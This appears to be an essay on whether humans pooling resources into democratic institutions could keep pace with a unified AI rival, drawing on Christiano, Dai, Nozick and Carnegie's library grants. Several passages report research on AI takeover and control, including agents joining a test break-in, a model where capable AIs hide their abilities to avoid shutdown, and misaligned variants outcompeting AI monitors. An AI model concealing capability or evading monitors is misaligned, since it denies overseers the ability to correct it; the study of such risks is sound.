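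The pooling reply works at best for a future in which many people hold shares. A single owner of everything has nobody to pool with, and would fund things for others only if their own values led them to. So anyone who likes the reply has a reason to care how humans divide their 99%.

### Whether people care enough

Many of the objections under Christiano's essay concern what people want, but some concern the numbers. One commenter supposed that a coin is worth only 100 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, and found that a one-coin tax would give each noble a tenth of a coin's worth of satisfaction. Another supposed that nobles also care about other nobles. If a noble cares equally about themselves, the nobles as a group and the peasants as a group, the tax they prefer falls to about 27%. If they care ten times as much about the nobles as a group as about the peasants, they don't want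 any tax.

Christiano agreed that it was odd to give the nobles 90% of all income and offered a more modest case, with a billion rich people and a billion poor. Each rich person cares about themselves five times as much as about all the poor together, and a dollar does a poor person 100 times as much good as a rich one. If every rich person gives a dollar to the poor, each rich person values the result at $20. None would give a dollar alone, since a single gift is worth only a few millionths of a cent to the giver.

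The commenter who worked out the 27% figure thought Christiano had chosen people who were just charitable enough to support a tax but not to give. If altruism varies, the most generous quarter of the population could pay for whatever the median person supports, as voluntary clubs and societies have often done. But giving alone takes far more altruism than supporting a tax. In the original kingdom, a noble wants some tax if they care at least a tenth as much about all the peasants together as about themselves. They start giving on their own only if they care 100 times as much about the peasants as about themselves. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, the number of nobles, and Christiano thought the factor would be over a million in a country like the United States.

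The commenter also found a way to close the gap without a tax. Suppose nobles are each responsible for 1,000 particular peasants, whom they care about as much as themselves. Each noble then voluntarily gives away 4,500 coins, the same 45%. Share-holders might fund local goods this way, each looking after a town. As the commenter noted, the scheme doesn't help with things the whole kingdom needs. It also makes every peasant dependent on one lord, which is the sort of thing critics of ownership dislike.

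Wei Dai doubted that most people want to end poverty in the way Christiano's model assumes. If they did, he would expect governments to negotiate binding agreements on foreign aid, as they have on pollution. Christiano pointed to the target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income. Dai replied that aid from these countries had fallen as a share of income since 1960, and that he saw no connection with the agreements they had signed. He also thought the model predicted that large countries would give a larger share, because a large country already captures more of the benefit of acting together. But the top givers at the time were the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden. Lukas Finnveden answered that small countries would often top such a list by chance. Christiano thought international coordination was generally too weak for its absence on aid to prove much, but he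 agreed that most of the difference between real aid budgets and what a utilitarian would spend comes from people not caring very much.

In Dai's model, by contrast, an altruistic part of each person controls a small, fixed fraction of their budget. Under Christiano's model, a joint agreement makes the common good cheaper and people buy far more of it, but under Dai's they spend the same 2% or 5% whatever it costs, so an agreement doesn't bring in any more money. Forethought tested preferences like Dai's and found that neither coordination nor a wider spread of resources made any difference. It also grants that these preferences match how people allocate money today, since people who learn that a charity is extremely effective rarely give it a larger share of their budget. It suspects that very rich people in the future will spend mostly on whatever they never get enough of, which would make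 Christiano's model more accurate, but nobody can check this yet.

People may also want institutions that serve only some people. Suppose a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a benefit to the world. An agreement with a billion compatriots is then worth ten times as much to them as an agreement with 10 billion humans. Pooling would then produce well-funded nations but no institution that includes everyone.

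Another commenter asked why rich people don't already vote for higher taxes on themselves. They may not have the preferences in the example, or they may not trust the government to spend the money as they would like. The second explanation suggests that share-holders would fund a common institution only if they already trusted it. One commenter objected to the use of nobles in the example, because real nobles took their income from the peasants by force, and it would make more sense to stop them than to tax them. Christiano granted that there might be easier and better things to do than raise taxes. Someone who thinks the largest share-holders got their galaxies unfairly will have the same objection to asking them for contributions.

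Judging by the comments, the premise that enough people want institutions seems plausible but unproven. Weak concern for each other is enough for Christiano's argument, and most people have at least that. But if they act on it by setting aside a fixed sum, becoming richer won't make them spend a larger share of their wealth on each other.

### Pledges that bind only together

An assurance contract is the obvious way to bind people without a government. Each person pledges to pay only if enough others pledge too.

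Suppose ten neighbours want a park, and every dollar spent on it is worth 20 cents to each of them. Anyone who spends $100 alone gets $20 worth of park. If all ten spend $100, each gets $200 worth. So they draw up a contract in which each pledges $100, and the pledges bind only if all ten sign. Signing is safe, because a neighbour who signs either pays $100 for $200 worth of park or pays nothing. The contract removes the fear of being the only one to pay, which is a large part of why people don't contribute.

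But if one neighbour refuses or forgets to sign, there is no park. To avoid this, they could lower the requirement to eight signatures. Then a neighbour who expects seven others to sign should sign, since their signature gets them $160 worth of park for $100. A neighbour who expects eight others to sign should not sign and use the park for free, because their own $100 would get them only $20 more worth of park. Each neighbour therefore has to guess how likely it is that their signature will decide whether the park is built.

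Forethought calculated what happens in larger groups. A thousand people can each sign a contract to pay $1, which takes effect if at least 900 sign. Each person values a dollar of the common good at one cent, so a successful contract gives each signer at least $9 of value for $1. If they all reason in the same way and can't see what the others do, each signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. It would also be stable for exactly 900 people to sign, since the contract would fail if any one of them didn't. But the group would then have to decide which 100 people don't sign, and everybody would like to be one of them.

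If 100 million people value the common good a thousandth as much as their private projects, an assurance contract among them almost always succeeds. If they value it a hundred-thousandth as much, the contract succeeds about once in 100,000 tries, even though success would give each signer $900 of value for $1. So assurance contracts can work among very many strangers, but only if the gains are far larger than seems necessary.

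A dominant assurance contract also pays signers a small sum if it fails. This makes signing more attractive to pessimists, but it doesn't affect people who expect the contract to succeed without them. Quadratic funding, which Christiano's essay mentions with some enthusiasm, attracts donors by matching their contributions, but somebody has to provide the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that no voluntary mechanism of certain kinds can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good that nobody can be excluded from. The proof covers mechanisms that people use only once, so a scheme with several rounds, in which people can see who has paid and respond, might do better.

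Advanced AI would probably help with some of this by making contracts easier to draft and promises easier to enforce. It could also give people a new way to cheat. If the designer of a contract can read everyone's values and includes only those who care about the park, people could alter their own minds to stop caring about it. They would avoid paying and still get the park their former selves wanted. The designer could commit in advance to include anyone who ever cared, but the owners could try to change their values before that commitment, which leads to another race. This is very speculative, but it suggests that better technology won't automatically remove the incentive to let others pay.

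Two other ways of funding common goods don't require a signed agreement. One is social pressure, which works in groups of hundreds or perhaps thousands, too few for most of the common goods the critics have in mind. The other is evidential cooperation in large worlds, which depends on the idea that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. If the universe contains huge numbers of distant agents who reason like a given owner, then an owner who gives a dollar to the common good learns that many of them probably give too, and an owner who keeps it learns that many of them probably don't. Free-riding no longer looks attractive, and even a sole owner of the galaxy has a reason to give. This works only for people who accept a disputed theory of rational choice, and Forethought's own writers disagree about how strong the effect would be. It could fund happy civilisations, but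 it wouldn't give anyone voting rights or access to a court.

### Owners who want no institution

A voluntary contract doesn't make people pay for things they don't want. Christiano would be happy for purely selfish people not to fund redistribution if there were a way to identify them. For some purposes, it hardly matters if they don't contribute. For example, if 95% of share-holders pay for a hospital, it can treat everyone.

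Voluntary membership is a serious problem when an institution's job is to stop people from doing something. If one owner refuses to join a ban on experiments that might destroy space, the others can pay inspectors to watch each other, but they have no authority over the dangerous owner. Buying that owner out, if they can afford it, would give everyone else a reason to refuse next time. Assurance contracts can raise money, but a ban also has to bind people who haven't signed.

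Forethought concludes that government taxation is currently the best way to fund moral public goods, though it wants more research on voluntary methods. It recommends spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a fairly small number of them, that can tax people for goods they vote for. It argues against futures in which individuals have total control over their own resources. This is awkward for the pooling reply, because one of the most developed arguments for pooling among the owners of galaxies ends by recommending that a government be able to tax those owners.

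A defender of the reply could say that share-holders would agree to such a government, since each gains from a rule that binds the others. But founding the government is itself a public good. An owner who stays outside while the rest set it up benefits from its work without paying taxes. The founders could prevent this by forcing everyone in, but then the owner hasn't chosen to pool anything. A rival that already acts as one agent doesn't need to negotiate an agreement like this.

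It would be easier to create the institution before dividing the resources. People who don't yet hold separate shares have less to protect, and they can make membership a condition of receiving a share. Christiano's suggestion that people bargain over the universe before they know who has won a lottery has the same advantage. But then the shares would come with a government that people founded before they were share-holders.

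## Whether pooled human institutions could keep up with unified rivals

People who set up a government before they divide their resources avoid the argument over who will pay for it. But they still share the world with whoever holds the other 1% of resources. If that rival is a single AI, it can act without holding elections or persuading members.

The benchmark has so far compared two AI designs, but it can also compare two ways of organising. Suppose thousands of people who make decisions together start with the same resources as a single unaligned AI and have their own AI that is just as good at finding strategies. If they end up with less influence, the cause is how they combine their efforts, and a better AI design wouldn't necessarily help.

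Scale alone could let an unaligned AI's wealth grow faster than humans' wealth. Suppose (the figures are invented) that projects that need at least 1% of the world's resources earn 30% a year and smaller ones earn 20%. An unaligned AI with 1% can take on the big projects by itself. Humans together own the other 99%, but each person owns too little to do the same, so they earn 20% unless they pool their resources.

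### Merging and governing

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared trading and merging as ways for two companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it becomes harder to make sure that managers serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to two AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both.

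Merging would be easiest for AIs with explicit goals. A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome. Two AIs that can write theirs down could agree on how much weight each function gets, build a successor that maximises the weighted total, and transfer everything they own to it. They would still have to check that the successor follows the agreed rule, but they wouldn't have to negotiate each later decision. Humans can't yet state their goals this precisely and would have to govern a joint venture instead. For this reason, Christiano worries in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that humans would fail to form 99 coalitions as efficient as the AIs' one.

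He doesn't expect this to be a big problem. The damage can't exceed what a large coalition gains in efficiency, and he thinks the arrangements share-holders could use to run a common fund would reduce the damage further.

Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) raises the difficulty that an AI that lets its user shut down or change it and its successors seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to someone else. If ten users each had an AI that obeyed only them, they would first have to agree on who could correct the merged AI. They could give that job to a committee, but the merger would then depend on a human institution.

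There is some evidence that AIs can act together in large numbers. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But agents working on the same test have much less to negotiate than AIs with different goals, so the case is weak evidence about whether such AIs could merge.

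### Institutions that suit some goals

The other failure is that effective institutions may be easier to build around some values than others. This would affect humans even if no AIs merged. Christiano's example is a society that ends up pursuing something like short-term metrics because big groups work much better when they do. He specifies "generalizations" of such metrics because a society that cared only about the short term would eventually lose to others, which would correct the problem. A hospital network that pursues patient numbers, then market share, then political influence could keep growing for centuries without making anyone healthier.

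Christiano thinks the problem of aligning institutions is manageable because institutions are weaker than people. He expects them to remain weaker over the medium term, and is somewhat optimistic that the principles that help people align AIs will also help them align institutions.

Companies are weak in Christiano's sense because they pass most of their gains on to people, but a company that needed no workers would pay no wages. Shareholders would still have a claim on its profits only if the law or their own AIs could make the company pay them. Christiano's reassurance is therefore stronger for today's institutions than for those that would exist in a long competition with AI.

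### One loss, or a loss every year

The harm from either failure depends on whether humans lose something once or grow more slowly from then on. If they spend most of their wealth on the present and later grow as fast as the AI, their share drops once and stays there. A slower growth rate has no such floor. If the human 99% grows by 2% a year and the rival's 1% grows by 3%, the two are equal after n years, where

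n = ln 99 / ln(1.03 / 1.02) ≈ 470.

At 20% and 30%, they are equal after about 57 years.

| Years | Human share at 2% against 3% | Human share at 20% against 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99% | 93% |
| 57 | 98% | 51% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |
| 470 | 50% | almost nothing |
| 600 | 22% | almost nothing |

After 470 years, the humans in the slower case are about 11,000 times richer than when they started, so they may not feel that anything has gone wrong.

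A temporary gap in growth rates does much less damage. If the rival grew by 30% a year and humans by 20% for only ten years, and both then grew at the same rate, humans would keep about 98%. But even a small gap can erase humans' lead if it lasts, which complicates Christiano's claim that the efficiency gains of a large coalition limit the harm. If merging makes the AIs only a tenth more productive, and they reinvest the gain and earn 11% a year while humans earn 10%, they still catch up after about 510 years. The small size of the gain protects humans if the competition ends before then, for example because everyone has settled all the space they can reach.

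Democratic deliberation could produce such a gap by leaving money idle. Suppose a fund earns 30% on each one-year project, but its members argue for a little over five months before they approve the next one. The fund grows by about 20% a year. If faster technology shortened each project to a month, at the same annual rate of return, equally long arguments would reduce the fund's growth to about 4% a year. The members could avoid most of this delay by voting on general rules and leaving individual projects to their AIs.

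In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight would probably fall far behind those that give AI more control, and that states which rely on human administrators would face similar pressure. AI can work around the clock and put new regulations into effect almost at once. These are good reasons to expect some gap, but there is little evidence on whether it would be one percentage point or ten.

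The past record of democracies is a poor guide too. Kulveit and colleagues think states extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. If so, any success democracies had in competition may have depended on a need for people that AI would remove.

Deliberation can also prevent expensive mistakes. A rival that grows by 30% a year but loses half its wealth once a decade averages only about 21% a year. If voters avoided disasters like that, their slower fund would nearly keep up. But nobody knows how often a unified AI would make such mistakes.

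### The power to stop a rival

A majority may not have to keep up with a rival minority, since it can stop the minority outright, as Christiano notes, or tax it. If the rival earns 30% a year and humans earn 20%, taxing a third of the rival's gains keeps their shares constant, and the humans don't need to understand how the rival makes its money.

The tax has to come early. If humans start it after 50 years, they keep a 64% share, because they have already lost the rest. They would need a heavier tax to win any of it back.

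A majority can do this only if it can act as one. Christiano says that people with strong scruples about how they gain resources would probably fall behind, unless the majority can "agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". But large groups of humans find it difficult to agree. Suppose that stopping the rival takes 5% of the world's resources and saves the 99 human groups 20% in total. Together they save four times what they use, but each group saves only about 0.2%, so none will provide the whole 5%, and each hopes that the others will.

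The power to tax or ban is therefore political, and it depends on the same institutions that may be slowing humans down. To use it, humans need a legislature that can reach decisions, inspectors who can find the rival's assets, and enough public support to sustain both while the rival offers favours to anyone who will overlook what it does.

Humans also can't count on AIs to maintain a legal system for the AIs' own use. The economist Robin Hanson argued that people could live safely on their property if AIs used the same laws with humans as among themselves. Dai replied that AIs that can merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace with each other.

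Regulation can also make rivals harder to identify. In the model in Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), humans shut down any AI that they know to be highly capable. If such AIs aren't too common and hiding their ability is easy enough, they all hide it, even an aligned one that values continuing to run. Humans can then no longer use tests to identify which AIs to shut down.

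### Bargaining with an AI that needs people less

In most of his paper, Mohseni asks whether humans and AI can keep a relationship that benefits both sides, which biologists call mutualism. In his model, they split a fixed total of resources. The test is whether humans are better off than before AI existed, when they had everything but used it less productively. If AI triples what humans can do with their resources, under his formula they need a third of the total to be as well off as before.

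The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could produce without human help. An AI that doesn't care about humans will pay for their help, but never more than the help is worth, so it gives up at most 1 − θ of the resources. Humans can also have leverage because they could do damage if the two sides fail to agree. Mohseni writes γ for that damage, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. Humans can end up better off than before AI only if

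x_h < 1 − θ + γ,

where x_h is the share they need. Suppose they need a third and can't do any damage. An AI that could produce half as much alone would give up at most half, which leaves room for a deal. One that could produce 80% alone would give up at most a fifth, so any deal it accepts leaves humans worse off than before.

In this model, γ includes the majority's power to stop a rival, and that power shrinks if the AI's output grows faster than the harm humans can do. If humans can destroy 40 units, they can threaten 40% of an AI's output when it produces 100 units, but only 4% when it produces 1,000. An AI that doesn't need humans will keep them above their old standard of living only if it cares about them or if they can still threaten a larger share of its output than they need to maintain that standard.

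Humans may not get a deal that benefits them, even when one is possible. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if the talks failed, which may be less than they had before AI. Mohseni proves that humans' agreed share never rises when the AI becomes more independent, when conflict would harm humans more, or when the AI gains bargaining power. In his hypothetical example of all three changes, an AI that doesn't care about humans already leaves them worse off than before AI when it could produce only about a third as much without them. He assumes, but does not show, that more capable AI brings these changes.

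Competition among AIs for human partners raises the human share, but only to 1 − θ, where θ is the fraction of the joint output that the AIs could produce alone. If θ is 90%, people get at most a tenth, however many AIs are bidding. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party, which would weaken the competition. Humans lose share when they compete with each other. If any one of several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal.

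Here institutions clearly make humans stronger, because a coalition that jointly controls the supply of what the AI depends on can keep its members from undercutting each other. But the benefits may go only to those members. In Mohseni's calculation, an elite of 5% with this control stays better off than before AI until the AI could do 92% of its work alone. Most other people fall behind much earlier, although this follows from his assumption that they bargain less effectively and lose more in a conflict.

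Competition can also favour AIs that keep more for themselves. Suppose that aligned variants leave 20% of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and confiscate 30% of each one's resources, the expected penalty is 15%, less than the 20% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants spread. If the monitors confiscate 50%, the expected penalty is 25% and misaligned variants die out. But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, then even at 50% confiscation, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than a fifth of it, because too few honest monitors are left.

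This result is less damaging to strategy-stealing than it may seem. The aligned variant falls behind because humans take resources out of the competition. Christiano's humans could leave most of their resources invested for their AI to grow, so they would lose ground only through what they consume. Mohseni also mostly treats AI as one party and humans as the other, whereas Christiano's humans have aligned AI that can work for them and defend them. Mohseni's findings apply most directly to people who have only their own labour and factories to bargain with.

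Lo and Zhao find a case in which competition favours alignment. Copies of one AI may share the same computers and so fail together. If people prefer to restart the systems that helped them, helping people works as insurance. The advantage disappears if AIs can restart themselves, or if people can't tell who helped. It can also disappear because people have a reason to leave the checking to others, since it takes effort and everybody shares the benefit. A tax-funded inspectorate could solve that last problem, which is another way institutions could make humans more competitive.

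### When the economy, culture and the state weaken together

A tax-funded inspectorate needs a government that answers to people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did the work, much of that money would stop reaching workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Cultures have also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AIs could keep spreading it.

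States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare states that live on AI profits to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Automated police and armies would weaken citizens further, since a government could put down protests without asking any human to do it.

These changes could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did, to weaken the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them. Using one system to repair another can also backfire. If a state taxes AI to support everyone who has lost their job, people regain an income but come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they hear.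 If voters get more control over the state to limit that power, AI that manipulates voters can do more damage.

Revenue from taxing the rival could give a government a good reason to protect it. This is a serious objection to the tax, though its strength depends on when the tax starts. A tax of a third on the gains of a rival with 1% of the world's resources would raise almost nothing compared with what humans earn. If humans wait until the rival has as many resources as they do, the same tax would raise half as much as humans earn.

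If people owned most of the AI economy, as in Christiano's example, they would still have an income without wages, and the argument about markets would be much weaker. Ownership helps less with the state, because workers can strike, while shareholders whose AIs do all the work have no equally simple way to refuse. It helps even less with culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue from mechanisms and historical parallels, and don't measure how fast people would lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose influence. That assumption may be wrong if failing states and markets can't keep chip factories and power stations running.

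Collective institutions can therefore make humans less competitive, but humans also need them to compete. They can delay investments and drift towards goals that are easy to organise around, though people can reduce these problems by leaving the investing to their AIs. Humans have no other obvious way to tax a rival, agree on who controls a joint AI or stop undercutting one another. Suppose that these institutions lower humans' annual growth from 20% to 18% and tax away half of the gains of a rival earning 30%. The rival then grows by 15% a year and never catches up. Without the institutions, humans would grow faster but lose their majority in 57 years.

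## Whether pooled funding yields democratic institutions

An institution that can tax a rival or forbid a dangerous experiment needs power over people who never agreed to it. Share-holders could fund that power without making it democratic, for example by hiring a security company that answers to its biggest customers. So the pooling reply also depends on its last premise, that share-holders would fund the kind of institution the critics wanted.

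A democratic institution, for this purpose, has three features. Its members have equal votes, however much each contributed. Membership doesn't depend on payment, so someone who owns nothing still belongs. And the people who fund it can't withdraw its authority when they dislike its decisions. A company lacks the first two, because votes come with shares and shares cost money. A tennis club may give each member one vote, but it expels people who stop paying. An assembly of ordinary citizens lacks the third if a foundation pays for it and decides each year whether to renew the budget. An institution with all three can still decide badly or oppress a minority, so these features are only a minimum.

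Pooling funds does not by itself lead to equal votes. Suppose one person owns 100 galaxies, 100 others own one each, and everybody considers putting half of what they have into a common fund. With equal votes, the large owner would supply 50 of the fund's 100 galaxies and have one of 101 votes. If the others would pool nothing without her, she gains by joining only if a galaxy spent by the assembly is worth more than half as much to her as one she spends herself. If they would pool their 50 galaxies anyway, she gains only if she prefers the assembly's choices to her own. She could also demand half the votes, and the others would find it hard to refuse because she contributes as much as all of them together.

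The voting rule also affects what the money buys. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and elections for the far future, uses a theory that leaders stay in power by satisfying a winning coalition, meaning enough supporters to remain in office. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government has $100 billion to spend. If ten large owners hold most of the votes, it can give each of them $10 billion. If it needs 50 million supporters, the same money comes to only $2,000 each, so spending it on a public good worth $3,000 to each of them is a better offer. A parliament that gave its donors votes in proportion to their gifts would tend to spend money on those donors.

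### Shares in everybody

In chapter 9 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick tells a story in which private sales end in equal votes. He calls the result "demoktesis", or ownership of the people by the people.

The story begins in the minimal state that Nozick defends, whose citizens think of ownership as a bundle of separate rights. A homeowner's neighbours might buy the right to choose the colour of the outside walls, while the homeowner still decides what happens indoors. Some people who want more money sell shares in rights over themselves, such as the right to choose their occupation, their clothes or which willing partner they marry. Others then offer rights that would be more useful to a buyer, such as "tax rights", which let the holder decide how much of the person's income goes to various purposes, and "draft rights", which let the holder decide whether the person has to fight.

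Often, one buyer or a small group ends up with all the rights a person has sold. Nozick says that this isn't unjust, because every sale was voluntary, but some people find it intolerable. New sellers therefore limit how many of their shares one owner can hold, and over time the shares spread until almost everybody has a say over almost everybody else. Shareholders have to attend separate meetings about a man's hairstyle and his way of life. To end the chaos, everyone trades shares at a three-day convention, after which each person owns one share in every right over every person. From then on, a single meeting makes general decisions for everybody, and each person has one vote.

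Young people join by exchanging ownership of themselves for shares in every member. Suppose the corporation has three members and a fourth joins. She signs herself over completely and receives a quarter share in each of the four people, herself included. Four quarters make one whole, so the members regard this as an even trade. If there were eight billion members, she would have one eight-billionth of the say over each person's life, including her own.

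A few young people refuse to sign. The corporation lets them leave, but no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months. They can't buy land on Earth and live on it independently, because the members read the founding rules as forbidding anyone to remove land from the corporation's control. Some members suggest letting the dissenters stay and deal with the corporation on their own terms. Others object that too many people might resign, leaving only those least able to look after themselves.

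Nozick wasn't recommending this arrangement, since he had already argued that no state beyond the minimal one is justified. He builds something recognisable as a modern democratic state from steps that are each "arguably unobjectionable" so that readers can consider what such a state is and how it relates its citizens to one another. The Fraser Institute's *Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023) takes the story to show that government expansion inevitably leads to rights violations. That reading fits badly with Nozick's comment that his state could arise "without any blatant violation of anyone's rights", and this possibility is what makes the story disturbing.

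Nozick follows it with the Tale of the Slave, which has nine cases. In the first, a brutal master beats a slave at whim. By the fifth, the master lets his slaves work wherever they like as long as they send him three sevenths of their wages. In the sixth, he lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on how to treat everybody, including the one slave who has no vote. In the last, the others count that slave's vote with their own, though it matters only if they tie. Nozick asks which step made it no longer the tale of a slave.

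Nozick also didn't think that an imaginary history could justify a real state. If people in the imaginary history consent to an institution and some real person wouldn't, he holds that the institution is unjust unless some other just history could have produced it. A defender of pooling therefore can't cite demoktesis as a substitute for people's actual consent.

The story also supports the pooling reply less than its ending suggests. Nozick introduces the equal shares with "lo and behold" and gives no reason for the trading to stop there. He says that prices fell because people were tired of meetings, but a rich shareholder who wanted control would see falling prices as a chance to buy. The limits on holdings might prevent this if somebody enforced them and people set them low enough, but Nozick says that sellers didn't set them very low because stricter limits made the stock less valuable.

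This way of gaining membership may not work in an automated economy either. Everyone in the story can join because everyone has rights over themselves to sell, and other people want those rights. A corporation that already had machines for every job would gain little from deciding what work a newcomer should do, so it would have little economic reason to give her a vote in exchange for rights over herself.

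Nozick considers another route to the same result, in which supporters of a larger state boycott anyone who stays out until everybody joins. He thinks this would almost certainly fail in a large society, because the holdouts could trade with each other and pay some participants to break the boycott. Someone who could live off their own galaxy would have even less to fear from a boycott.

### Contributions that holders can take back

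In the sixth case of the slave's tale, Nozick says that if the master transfers his power to the 10,000 slaves so that he "cannot withdraw it", the slave who has no vote has a new master with 10,000 heads. Whether the people who hand over power can take it back matters just as much for a pooled institution, and either answer is a problem for the pooling reply.

Suppose share-holders can withdraw their contributions, and a court that gets 40% of its budget from one owner has to decide a case against her. The judges have formal authority over her, but they know the court's survival depends on her funding, so she doesn't need to threaten them.

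Now suppose that nobody can withdraw, and that the owner who paid for 40% of the court has the same vote as everybody else. Her gift helped fund the court, but it gives her no special power over it and gives nobody else a reason to obey it. Power over the court and the reason to obey it now come only from the equal votes.

A defender can accept this second outcome, since the share-holders would have the democracy the reply promised. The dilemma shows that the institution's goodness wouldn't come from people having bought it, not that pooling can't produce a democratic institution. The same court would have an equal claim to be democratic if citizens had created it by treaty or revolution.

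A defender can also say that the first outcome is normal, because every state depends on revenue. Governments listen when companies threaten to move abroad. Goldstein and Salib even treat this dependence as protection for citizens. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government living on taxes from AI would neglect its people, as some oil states do. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory of such rentier states concerns income from outside the domestic economy, which a few people can collect. If citizens owned the AIs and paid tax on the income, they could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, which would put pressure on the state as a strike does today.

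This reply works when the contributors are many and roughly equal. If 100 million people each supply a hundred-millionth of the budget, none of them has much power over the government, but together they can stop it from ignoring them. If ten people supply most of the budget, the same power gives those ten a veto. Taxes also differ from voluntary contributions because a taxpayer has no right to stop paying. A state that can collect from an unwilling billionaire doesn't need that billionaire's consent to exist, even if losing the money would hurt.

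Goldstein and Salib think that democracy could cope with concentrated ownership too. If one private company owned all AI labour, they argue, voters could easily decide to seize its property or regulate it heavily. But this assumes that the police and the army would obey the voters. If the company's AIs also ran the police, voters could not force the company to comply.

The other reply is that founders can give up control for good. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that might revolt. The elite could promise higher taxes on itself, but the poor expect it to break the promise once the danger has passed. So the elite gives them the vote, which is much harder to take back. This plausibly explains how owners come to accept equal votes, but they do so out of fear, so the model would apply less well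 to shareholders whom nobody could threaten. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure that owners will become that secure, because technology may put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary people.

### What Carnegie's library grants required

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie gave away so many buildings that his grants are a useful test of irrevocable gifts. From 1881, he and later his foundation spent about $56 million on 2,509 public libraries, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Andrew Carnegie’s Library Legacy* (2025). Of these, 1,681 were in 1,412 U.S. communities. He wanted each library to be a public institution that its community would "accept and maintain".

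James Bertram, the foundation's secretary, handled the requests. In *Letter from Carnegie Corporation of New York, April 13th, 1914*, Bertram (1914) offered the town of Burlington, Washington, $5,000 for a building if the town provided a site and its council passed a resolution to spend at least $500 a year on a free public library. The foundation also wanted to approve the plans before anybody spent money on them.

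The letter doesn't mention taxes. The Oregon Encyclopedia describes the condition as a "maintenance fund" of at least 10% of the building's cost, but adds that most communities had to use taxes to provide it. Bertram was more explicit with a woman who offered to run a library from her post office. According to *The Women of Rutherford College North Carolina* (LHRT News, 2026), he told her that Carnegie paid only for buildings, and only in towns willing to support them with taxes, and that town officials would have to contact him themselves. *Andrew Carnegie Built 1,700 Public Libraries* (Price, 2018) cites the historian Wayne Wiegand as saying that communities had to commit to this permanently.

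On these terms the taxpayers became the main funders. After ten years, Burlington would have spent as much as the foundation had given. An endowment earning 5% would have needed $10,000, twice the grant, to cover the $500 a year that the town promised.

The grants do well on the third feature, since the libraries didn't depend on the donor's continued approval. The foundation made its last building grants in 1917, and Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) found that about 1,280 of the American libraries, roughly three quarters, were still operating and acknowledging their link to Carnegie. In Braddock, Homestead and Duquesne in Pennsylvania, however, Carnegie's steel company owned and maintained the libraries and delivered coal to heat them, according to Wikiwand's *Carnegie library*, so readers could not have voted out the people responsible if the coal had stopped.

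The grants added little to what the towns already had on the other two features. The libraries were free to use, but the equal votes (as far as Americans had them in 1914) came from town governments that predated the grants. Bertram couldn't accept the postmistress's offer because she had no power to commit her neighbours' taxes. The grants are good evidence that a rich person can give something away permanently, but they don't show that a gift can create a democratic authority where none exists.

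An irrevocable gift can also leave an institution short of money. Even if one council resolves to fund it in perpetuity, the funding still depends on later councils to pay. In the Pennsylvania borough of Carnegie, the council agreed to a 20-year funding contract with its library, which opened in 1901. The library association ACLA reports that the contract doubled the borough's annual payment to $70,000 in 2017, with further rises to $100,000 by 2022, and essentially made the library viable for the first time in its 115 years.

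Founders in a rapidly growing economy might avoid annual pledges by leaving a large endowment. At a return of 30% a year, less than $1,700 would produce Burlington's $500 every year. But if the whole economy also grew by 30% a year, it would be almost 14 times larger after a decade, while the institution would still receive $500 a year. A library might manage on that, but an inspectorate monitoring fast-growing rivals would need a budget that grew with them, and so would need people or organizations it could tax.

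A permanent gift doesn't have to come with equal votes either. Enoch Pratt and his wife permanently deeded a library to the city of Baltimore in 1888, but trustees ran it. According to Judge Delaplaine's court opinion, the trustees had to report every year, and the city could go to court if they abused their powers. This gave citizens some legal protection against bad management, but not a vote each on how to run the library.

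### Benefactors and public functions

In *The Gospel of Wealth*, Carnegie argued that a rich man should manage his surplus as a trustee for poorer people, "doing for them better than they would or could do for themselves".

Emma Saunders-Hastings objects to relationships of this kind in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). She argues that generosity can be paternalistic and can give donors a power over public life that other citizens lack, even when the gifts do good. Towns could refuse Carnegie's grants, but they couldn't ask for a sewer instead, so his preferences still influenced how hundreds of councils spent their own taxes. The West Virginia Encyclopedia reports that only four grants were accepted in that state. Most of the communities that refused couldn't raise the 10% or find a site, while leaders in Charleston wanted a bigger library than $45,000 would buy.

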